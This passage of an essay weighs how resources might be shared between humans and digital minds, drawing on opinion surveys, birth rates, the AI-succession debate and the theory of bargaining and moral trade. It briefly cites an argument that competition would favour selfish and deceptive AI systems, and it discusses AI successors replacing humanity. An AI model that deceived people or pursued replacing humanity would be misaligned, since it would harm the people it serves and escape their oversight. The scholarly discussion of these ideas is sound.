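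These answers depend heavily on the question, though. When asked about extinction alone, 63% of Americans agreed that reducing the risk should be the very highest priority. A pollster who asked only whether humans should have as many resources as possible might get a similarly misleading yes.

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tried to separate concern for the victims of a catastrophe from concern for humanity's future. They described three outcomes: no catastrophe, one that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. Then they asked whether the difference was greater between the first two outcomes or between the last two. Someone who cares mainly about the number of deaths would choose the first two, while someone who cares mainly about the future would choose the last two, because humanity could recover from losing 80% of its members.

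Only 23% of the British participants who answered this question chose the second difference. The proportion rose to 50% when the researchers reminded people to think about long-term consequences, and to 77% when they said that survivors would go on to a very long and much happier future. Among Americans, it rose from 19% to 39% and then 67%. When the victims were zebras, 44% of the British sample chose the second difference, perhaps because the individual deaths troubled them less and they thought more about the species.

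The happy future in this experiment would not take many resources, because the researchers said that humanity would recover "to its original size". The people who chose the second difference were therefore not responding to the idea of galaxies full of humans. Policy C could provide everything in the description. It is less clear whether policy B could, because the extinction outcome also destroyed all human knowledge and culture and left no digital minds behind. Participants might have minded extinction less if flourishing digital minds had preserved that knowledge and culture.

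### Impartial concern and digital minds

*Beyond Sacrificial Harm* (Kahane, Everett and colleagues, 2017) introduced a questionnaire that measures two parts of utilitarian thinking separately. *Impartial beneficence* is concern for everyone's well-being, near or far. *Instrumental harm* is willingness to sacrifice some people to benefit more. A person could want happy digital minds to fill the galaxies but refuse to harm a single human to make room for them. She would have a moral reason to choose policy C over policy B, even though B produces slightly more happiness.

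Law, Syropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping the moral architecture of effective and extraordinary altruism*, gave this questionnaire to 119 effective altruists, who try to do as much good as they can with their time and money. They also gave it to 65 people who had donated an organ to a stranger, and to 176 members of the public with similar demographics. The effective altruists scored highest on impartial beneficence and the public lowest. But the organ donors valued loyalty to their own groups more than the public did, so people who make great sacrifices for strangers can still be partial to their own groups.

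A high score does not show that someone would care about digital minds. *People Who Identify with All of Humanity* quotes one statement from the questionnaire, that people should feel obliged to give a kidney to someone with kidney failure. A person could agree strongly with that and still think that computers never matter. The paper also links identifying with all of humanity to making less of a moral distinction between close and distant people, but someone could be impartial among humans and still favour humans over everything else.

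The Sentience Institute's AIMS surveys asked Americans about AI more directly. In 2023, 38% supported legal rights for sentient AI, and 69% supported a ban on developing it (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds*, 2025). A person can consistently support both, as Agar's argument against creating superior beings suggests. But a right not to suffer cruelty is very different from a right to 99.99% of resources, so even the 38% who supported legal rights might reject policy C.

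Another survey, by Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), covered 582 AI researchers and 838 members of the American public. More respondents supported protecting the welfare of AI systems with subjective experience than opposed it, but support was far weaker than for protecting animals or the environment.

Caviola and Saad asked experts to predict public opinion, not how they themselves would divide resources. The experts thought moderate public support for protecting digital minds from harm might emerge within ten years of the first one, but expected support for full civil rights to stay limited. They also expected the public to underestimate how much well-being digital minds could have. If the public does underestimate this, many people with impartial ambitions might oppose policy C because they don't realise how well it serves those ambitions.

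We can learn even less from these surveys about ambitions for human excellence, human culture or biological life. For example, Law and colleagues measured people's moral concern for plants and natural environments, but someone can care deeply about forests without wanting to spread them to every planet.

### What birth rates show

People's behaviour also suggests that few want as many descendants as possible. Women had about five children each on average in the 1960s and, according to United Nations estimates, just over two by 2024. In most rich countries, women now have too few children to keep the population from shrinking without immigration. If most people wanted to maximise their descendants, they would presumably have raised more children as they grew richer.

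Many people have fewer children than they would like because housing is expensive or they cannot find a partner, but the family sizes they consider ideal are also modest. In a 2023 Gallup poll, 45% of Americans said the ideal number of children for a family was three or more, though very few said more than four.

Some religious communities are an exception. There were about 5,000 Amish in North America in 1900, and their numbers have since doubled roughly every twenty years. At that rate, there would be eight billion of them less than three centuries from now. Ultra-Orthodox Jewish women in Israel have more than six children on average. Such groups are a small part of humanity now, but they could become a large part if their children stay and keep having large families.

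That condition may fail. The Hutterites, another communal Christian group in North America, averaged about ten children per woman in the mid-twentieth century and now have far fewer. Large families also do not show that parents have an unlimited ambition for the species. Some parents want to obey a religious duty, and others enjoy having many children. They might be content if humanity stayed the same size.

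### Why behaviour may change with wealth

People's current choices are weak evidence about what they would do with a galaxy's resources. Raising a child takes years of a parent's time, and higher wages make that time more expensive. If machines did most of the work, some people might want fifty children. A few very rich or powerful men have used their position to have many children. Moulay Ismail, who ruled Morocco until 1727, reportedly fathered more than 800.

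There is also a more general problem. Most wants are satiable, so as people get richer, any want that is not satiable will take up more and more of their spending, however weak it was at first. Suppose that a woman values her own consumption, *x*, logarithmically, and also has a very slight wish for more human lives, on which she spends *y*. If she measures both in years of present-day income, the total value to her might be:

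ln *x* + *y*/1,000,000

She spends everything on herself until she has a million years' income, because up to that point an extra year's income adds more value when spent on her own life than on creating other people. Nobody watching her today could tell her from someone who did not care how many humans exist. But if she had 10<sup>15</sup> years' income, she would spend all but a billionth of it on creating people. If her wealth were then cut to 0.01% of that, she would lose nearly 99.99% of the value she could have had.

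Some people with ordinary lives could therefore have unlimited ambitions that have never affected what they do. This possibility seems a stronger reason to doubt the 90% figure than a few enthusiasts are. But nobody knows how many people, if any, have such a wish, or whether it would be for human lives in particular. If her slight wish were for happy minds of any kind, policy C would serve it very well.

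Reflection could also change what people want. Schubert and colleagues found that people who did better on a test of reflective thinking were more likely to think extinction uniquely bad. In Caviola's experiment, telling people to think hard shifted their preferences towards total happiness. These results suggest that some people would care more about large numbers if they thought longer. But a few minutes of thought in an online survey tell us little about what someone would want after a century of thought. More reflection might also persuade people to count digital minds.

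### The dispute over AI successors

A few people openly say they would welcome AI replacing humanity. Shiller argues for replacement because artificial creatures could have better lives, but the best-known advocates usually give other reasons. The roboticist Hans Moravec, in *Robot* (1999), called future machines our "mind children" and thought that humans should give them every advantage, then bow out when humans could no longer contribute.

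Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, defended a similar position in a 2023 talk called "AI Succession" and a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He argued that succession is inevitable because humanity has no unified government to stop it, researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works and will not stop at the human level, and the most intelligent beings will gain power and resources over time. Even if this argument is right, people could still regret the result. Sutton is glad because people can see AI systems as their offspring and be proud of them, though he accepts that others may see them as strangers.

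Daniel Faggella, who writes about the future of AI, wants a "worthy successor", an intelligence so capable and morally valuable that people would gladly let it decide the future. He thinks it would have to be conscious and able to keep developing new abilities and forms of value. Since he doubts that a race between companies would produce one, he wants governments to coordinate before anyone builds it. Guillaume Verdon, a founder of the "effective accelerationist" movement, cares less about the form intelligence takes. The movement declared no particular allegiance to biological life in its 2022 statement of principles.

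Elon Musk, among the best-known objectors, has often said that Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, called him a "speciesist" for wanting to protect humanity from AI. Musk says he accepts the description because he is on the side of humans. The physicist Max Tegmark also describes their argument in *Life 3.0* (2017). In his account, Page defends digital life as a desirable next step in cosmic evolution. Both versions come from people who disagree with Page, so they may not represent his view fairly.

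Hendrycks doubts that the successors would be good. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), he argued that competition between companies and militaries would favour selfish and deceptive AI systems. Someone who hoped for flourishing digital minds could share this worry. Others object that a few engineers have no right to decide for everyone. In 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it.

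Robin Hanson replies to the fear of replacement by AI by pointing out that our biological descendants would eventually become very different from us too. This is a good reply to someone who wants the future to keep present-day values, but not to a parent who fears that AI will kill her children.

The two sides mostly disagree about policy B. The objectors want humans to survive, be safe and have a say in what happens, and they rarely argue that humans need every galaxy. Many of them could therefore accept policy C if they trusted the digital minds to keep to it. Policy C would leave nearly everything to the successors the advocates hope for.

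### Why a few maximisers could matter

Even if very few people have unlimited ambitions, they could end up with a large part of the resources that go to humans. People with satiable ambitions have little reason to keep acquiring resources once they have enough, but maximisers always do. If 1% of people own 1% of human wealth and reinvest it at 3% a year, while everyone else spends what they earn and keeps the same wealth, the 1% would own half of all human wealth after about 155 years. Similarly, people who have large families could come to make up a large part of the population.

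Maximisers may also be unusually willing to work for what they want. Schubert and colleagues recruited 71 people who considered reducing existential risk the most important cause. Of those who answered the question about the three outcomes, 86% thought extinction uniquely bad even when the question didn't describe a happy future, compared with about a fifth of the public. This suggests that the people most active in shaping the distant future may want very different things from the average respondent. It doesn't show that the belief made them committed, because they were recruited through effective altruist newsletters and groups devoted to this cause.

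They could have even more influence if they ran the companies or governments that built the first digital minds. A single head of an AI company who wanted as many human lives as possible might block policy C, even if a billion other people would be happy with it. A total utilitarian in the same position might push for policy B.

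## Dividing resources between ambitions that conflict

Suppose a man who wants there to be as many human lives as possible has the power to block policy C. He will accept it only if it gives him more than he could expect to get by refusing. Policy C easily does this for people with satiable ambitions, but probably not for him.

### The arithmetic of two ambitions

If humans get a share *s* of all resources, the man gets a fraction *s* of what he wants, because his ambition is linear and counts only humans. A total utilitarian gets about 1 − *s* of what she wants, so the two fractions add up to about 1 whatever *s* is.

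The result is different for an ordinary person with satiable wants. The table assumes that the value she gets from resources grows as a very small power of the amount she has, so that a 0.01% share gives her 90% of the value she would get from having everything.

| Human share | Man | Utilitarian | Their sum | Ordinary person | Sum for ordinary person and utilitarian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
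| 0.01% | 0.0001 | 0.9999 | 1 | 0.90 | 1.90 |
| 10% | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.97 | 1.87 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.99 | 1.49 |
| 100% | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

These sums show whether dividing resources achieves more than a lottery would. A coin toss between policies A and B gives everyone half of what they want on average, so the sum for any pair is 1. Policy C nearly doubles that for the utilitarian and the ordinary person. For the utilitarian and the man, every division is only as good as some lottery. If the man gets 30% of the resources and the utilitarian gets 70%, each values their share as much as the same percentage chance of getting everything. The sums don't measure how good an outcome is, since satisfying one person may matter more than satisfying another.

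The utilitarian also values human well-being, so strictly she gets 1 − *s* + *s*/120 at the illustrative ratio of 120 to 1. This still falls linearly as *s* rises, so a division still has no advantage over a lottery.

Some ambitions fall between these cases. If a person's value grows as the square root of resources, the sum of her value and the utilitarian's is highest, at 1.25, when humans get a quarter of everything. When humans get 0.01%, the sum is only 1.01. If her value grows as the square of resources, an even split gives her a quarter of what she wants, and the sum is 0.75. On average, she and the utilitarian would both do at least as well with a coin toss for everything.

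### The incentive to gamble

The man values a 1% chance of everything, with a 99% chance of nothing, 100 times as much as a guaranteed 0.01% share. He would gamble at any chance of winning above 0.01%. The ordinary person values the guaranteed share 90 times as much as the 1% gamble, and she would gamble only if her chance of winning were above 90%. The utilitarian already has nearly everything under policy C, so she would gamble only if her chance were above 99.99%.

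This weakens one of the main arguments for sharing. Nobody knows who will build the first superintelligent AI, so Bostrom and colleagues suggest that most people would benefit from something like insurance, which would redistribute some of the gains no matter who won. This assumes that most people become much less interested in extra wealth as they get richer. The man's interest doesn't decline in this way, so he has no use for the insurance.

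He might still want to avoid a fight. Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, argues that agents with different values who compete for power may do better on average by compromising than by fighting for everything. This can be true even when both ambitions are linear, because fighting destroys resources. Suppose the man had a 1% chance of winning a war that destroyed 20% of all resources. On average, the war would give him 0.8% of what he wants and the utilitarian 79.2%. Both would do better with a peaceful split that gave humans between 0.8% and 20.8%. But he would reject the 0.01% offered by policy C unless his chance of winning were below about 0.0125%.

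This kind of peace depends on how strong each side is. If a new weapon raised the man's chance of winning from 0.01% to 1%, an agreement he had been glad to sign would become a bad deal for him. The agreement's collapse could be a disaster for billions of people with satiable ambitions who never wanted to gamble. He also should not expect to win because he thinks he is right. Moorhouse and MacAskill see no reason why people with the correct moral view would be more likely to win by force.

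An agreement might also have to survive many crises. Bostrom and Shulman warn that if wars and revolutions keep happening at their historical rate but on digital timescales, a human would have to live through an implausible number of them. For example, if digital minds experienced a thousand years in each calendar year and had one major war per century of their own time, there would be ten major wars per calendar year. They also worry about a race to claim resources in space, because whoever grew fastest could eventually coerce everyone else easily.

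The proposed remedy is the "treaty bot", an AI system that enforces an agreement. Two sides that distrust each other could build one together, but this would fail if one side could hide a flaw from the other. Alternatively, the less capable side could design the system and the more capable side could inspect it. This would fail if the less capable side, which might well be the humans, couldn't design a good enough one. Even a perfect treaty bot would only stop the man from breaking an agreement, and wouldn't give him a reason to sign one that offered him 0.01%.

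### Moral trade

People who disagree can sometimes do better by trading than by dividing resources between them. *Moral Trade* (Ord, 2015) defines moral trade as "trade that is made possible by differences in the parties' moral views". In its first example, Victoria is a vegetarian who cares about animals, and Paul gives a tenth of his income to fight global poverty. Paul agrees to stop eating meat if Victoria gives 1% of her income to fight poverty. Each makes a small sacrifice for something the other cares about more, and both think the world is better as a result.

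His other example is closer to the dispute between the man and the utilitarian. Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a gun rights charity, and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a gun control charity. Since the two donations would roughly cancel out, they agree to give all the money to Oxfam, which they both support. They remain completely opposed about guns, and they gain only because they agree about something else. To make a similar trade, the man and the utilitarian would also need a cause they both support.

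Whether a deal is an improvement depends on what would happen without it, which Ord calls the default. If humans already own everything, the man would refuse policy C because it takes 99.99% of that away from him, but he would be foolish to refuse if digital minds already control everything. People who disagree about the default may therefore disagree about whether policy C is generous to him or takes what is his.

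Ord also discusses lotteries. Two people could spend an afternoon on separate projects or work together on one of them. Each would slightly prefer working alone to joining the other's project, but they achieve much more together, so they may both do better by tossing a coin to choose a shared project. Similarly, if a universe under one plan could achieve much more than a divided one, the man and the utilitarian might both prefer a lottery to *any* division.

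#### Trust and false claims

According to Ord, the main practical obstacle to moral trade is trust. Victoria needs to know that Paul has stopped eating meat, which she could check, and that he wouldn't have stopped anyway, which is much harder to find out. The possibility of payment could also encourage bad behaviour. Someone who thinks animals don't matter might start eating meat in the hope that somebody will pay him to stop.

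A negotiation over the universe could give people a similar reason to exaggerate. Nash bargaining, a standard model of negotiation, picks the agreement that maximises the product of both sides' gains over having no agreement. If both sides have linear ambitions and would otherwise get nothing, each gets half of the resources. If instead one side's value has a ceiling, and a hundred-millionth of all resources gets it halfway there, that side receives only about 0.01% of the resources. This still gives its members 99.99% of what they want, but they could get 5,000 times as many resources by convincing the other side that their ambitions were linear too. A rule that gives more to people who are harder to satisfy may therefore lead many people to overstate their ambitions.

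Linear wants matter more to people as they get richer, so Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* suggests that people may be much easier to satisfy if they bargain now. This is a good reason to seek an agreement early. However, people who accepted a small share while they were poor might regret it later, so an early agreement may not be any easier to keep than a later one.

### Goods that serve both sides

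Some uses of resources might satisfy two ambitions at once. Forethought gives the example of hedonists, who want bliss, and objective-list theorists, who mainly want wisdom. They could create a society of beings who are both very blissful and very wise, rather than divide the resources.

Digital minds descended from humans might play this role for the utilitarian and a woman who wants her culture to spread without limit. They could include uploads, and new minds that uploads and humans raise together. Suppose these minds produce 80% as much well-being as the most efficient minds would, and the woman counts them as full members of her culture. If they get all the resources, the utilitarian gets 80% of what she wants and the woman gets 100%, for a sum of 1.8.

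They could also combine this with a division of resources. For each percentage point of resources that goes to digital descendants instead of the most efficient minds, the utilitarian loses a fifth of a point and the woman gains a whole point. If each kind of mind gets half the resources, the utilitarian gets 90% and the woman 50%. The utilitarian would still prefer policy C, which gives her 99.99%, so she has reason to offer a split only if the woman could otherwise block policy C or start a damaging fight.

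The 80% is only an assumption. If the most efficient minds were a thousand times better than anything recognisably human, the sum would be barely above 1, and the compromise would lose almost all its benefit. Forethought thinks large gains are unlikely between two linear views that don't discount the future, because each view's best use of resources may be very specific.

Even if the 80% were right, anyone who counts only biological humans, or only biological life, would reject the compromise. Someone who thinks computers cannot be conscious might also reject it, and a utilitarian who expected to win a fight might refuse to give up a fifth of an astronomical amount of well-being.

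#### Agreements among many people

Shared goods become more attractive as more people contribute to them. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* gives the example of people who value simulations of themselves a thousand times as much as happy, flourishing people in general, and who care almost nothing about simulations of anyone else. If a million equally rich people each pay for simulations of themselves, each gets only what she can afford alone. If they all agree to create flourishing people instead, each gets a million times as much of something she values a thousandth as much, which makes her a thousand times better off by her own standards.

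Parties with conflicting ambitions could agree to spend their resources on a good they all value, instead of each funding her own favourite. Forethought thinks that other kinds of moral trade work less well when everyone has linear preferences. With two equally rich parties, each gains from the agreement only if she values the shared good more than half as much as her own favourite, but with 10,000 parties, just over a ten-thousandth as much is enough. This kind of agreement might therefore do more for 10,000 rival human cultures than for a dispute between humans and digital minds. It would also need enforcement, because each culture would do best if all the others contributed to the shared good while it spent its own resources on itself.

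### Different places, times and materials

Two groups can also gain from trade if they want resources in different places. Forethought describes an arrangement much like Bostrom's Milky Way preserve, in which people with common-sense moral views get our galaxy and total utilitarians get all the others within reach. This works because one galaxy is enough for the first group. It would not work with the man, because he would want the other galaxies too.

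Differences in patience have the same limitation. Suppose a woman cares 1% less about each year than the one before, and resources are available at a steady rate. She could give up everything after the first thousand years and lose less than 0.005% of what she values. The utilitarian, who cares equally about all years, would gladly take the later ones. But someone who wants as many human lives as possible, whenever they occur, is just as patient as the utilitarian.

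Forethought also suggests that groups may want different natural resources, and this might help the man more. Suppose he wants as many people as possible to live on planets. Planets catch so little starlight that he could have every habitable planet and the digital minds would lose almost none of their energy. Their solar collectors would only need to leave gaps for starlight to reach the planets. His ambition and the utilitarian's would both be almost completely satisfied.

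This is a much better offer than 0.01% of everything, but only if he cares about planets. If he wants as many human lives as possible anywhere, he will want people to build space habitats out of the remaining matter and light them with the remaining starlight, and the two sides will be in full conflict again. They should therefore find out what he wants to fill with people before they divide anything by percentages.

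### Threats

Bargaining can also leave people worse off than if they had never met. In Forethought's example, Bob cares a lot about the mistreatment of animals and Alice doesn't care at all. She threatens to mistreat many animals unless he gives her resources, which she will use for things he considers worthless. Whether he gives in or refuses, he will probably think the world is worse than it would have been without her.

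A total utilitarian would be especially vulnerable to threats because she cares about suffering in every mind. The man could threaten to create miserable digital minds unless she gave humans a larger share. She could make similar threats about miserable humans, but she would be reluctant to carry them out because she wants only to maximise happiness. Forethought worries more generally that people with the correct moral view may be less willing to make threats, and could lose most of their resources to people who are more willing.

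The damage such threats could do depends on how heavily suffering counts. MacAskill tentatively gives suffering about four to ten times as much weight as happiness. At a weight of ten, people who used the whole 0.01% human share to carry out threats would cancel only about 0.1% of the value that digital minds created with the rest. But if a unit of resources could do 10,000 times as much harm as good, that same share would cancel almost all of it. Someone who holds such a view should care more about preventing threats than about the exact size of anyone's share.

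Threats may be hard to prevent by law. Forethought expects that superintelligent AI could make contracts unbreakable, which would help with honest trades. But it doubts whether everyone would agree to a legal system that reliably stopped threats, or whether such a system would last.

### A larger human share

The most obvious concession is to give humans more. Bostrom and Shulman suggest three possible minimums, and say that the case for each is weaker than for the one before:

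| Minimum | Share of all resources | Compared with 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| A fantastically good life for everybody, with the option of becoming "posthuman" | Not stated | Probably far less |
| One quadrillionth of all resources for each person | 0.0008% for eight billion people | About a twelfth |
| A significant fraction for the humanity that exists at the time | For example, 10% | 1,000 times as much |

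If 10<sup>20</sup> stars are within reach, a quadrillionth of them is 100,000 stars. The small-share proposal would give each person more than a million stars. Policy C would therefore provide far more than most people could use for themselves, but far less than the 10% suggestion.

Bostrom and colleagues argue for a minimum share on grounds that don't depend on anyone's ambitions. Developing superintelligent AI could endanger everybody, including a little girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of it, so fairness requires that she also receive some of the benefits if it goes well. This is a strong argument for giving everyone a share, but it doesn't show that the share should be as large as 10%.

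Raising the human share from 0.01% to 10% makes the man 1,000 times better off, while the utilitarian loses about a tenth of what she wants. The ordinary person goes from getting 90% of what they want to about 97%. If everyone would keep to policy C, this seems a bad trade, since the utilitarian loses more than the ordinary person gains. The main benefit of the larger share is that the man would then gamble only if his chance of winning were above 10%. If many people like him had a 1% or 5% chance of seizing everything, a larger share could be a reasonable way to keep the peace. But it could also give them more resources to prepare for war.

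### Who divides the human share

Any share for humanity has to be divided among people who want different things. If everyone alive got an equal portion under policy C, the man would control about 1.25 million stars. Most other people would use their portions for something else, so the resources devoted to his ambition might be far less than 0.01%.

The division also depends on whether past generations count. Bostrom and Shulman think it is possible that they should be equal beneficiaries, for example by having others carry out their wishes. They find it very plausible that past generations should get at least some consideration, such as more than 1% of humanity's share. About 100 billion people have ever lived, so if all of them counted equally, the living would get about 8% of the human share.

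Trade among humans could help the man. Someone with satiable wants might need only a thousand of her 1.25 million stars. If everyone like her gave up the rest, people with unlimited ambitions could acquire more than 99.9% of the human share. But they would have to offer something that someone with a thousand stars still lacks. Land on Earth is a good candidate, because it is scarce and many people would love to have more. The man doesn't care where human lives take place, so he should be happy to trade a house by the sea for a few thousand solar systems.

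He would then have to compete with other people who always want more, possibly including some who aren't idealists. Forethought suggests that some people might want ever more galaxies as collector's items, or ever more shrines to themselves. People with similar values may not be each other's best trading partners. If Annie and Bob both care about worship but worship different gods, each may gain more by trading with Claudia, who cares about the environment, than with the other.

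Whoever controls the division could also shut out ambitions that would otherwise be easy to satisfy. Forethought warns that under majority rule, most people might ban something they don't much value even though a minority values it highly. Concentrated power carries a similar risk, because a small ruling group may include nobody who cares about a particular minority's values. Bostrom and colleagues note that a generous and very powerful actor could satisfy many different values, but that giving many people some influence over the future could do the same. Spreading influence seems safer, since a person whose ambition needs only a few stars could then set them aside without persuading a ruler or a majority.
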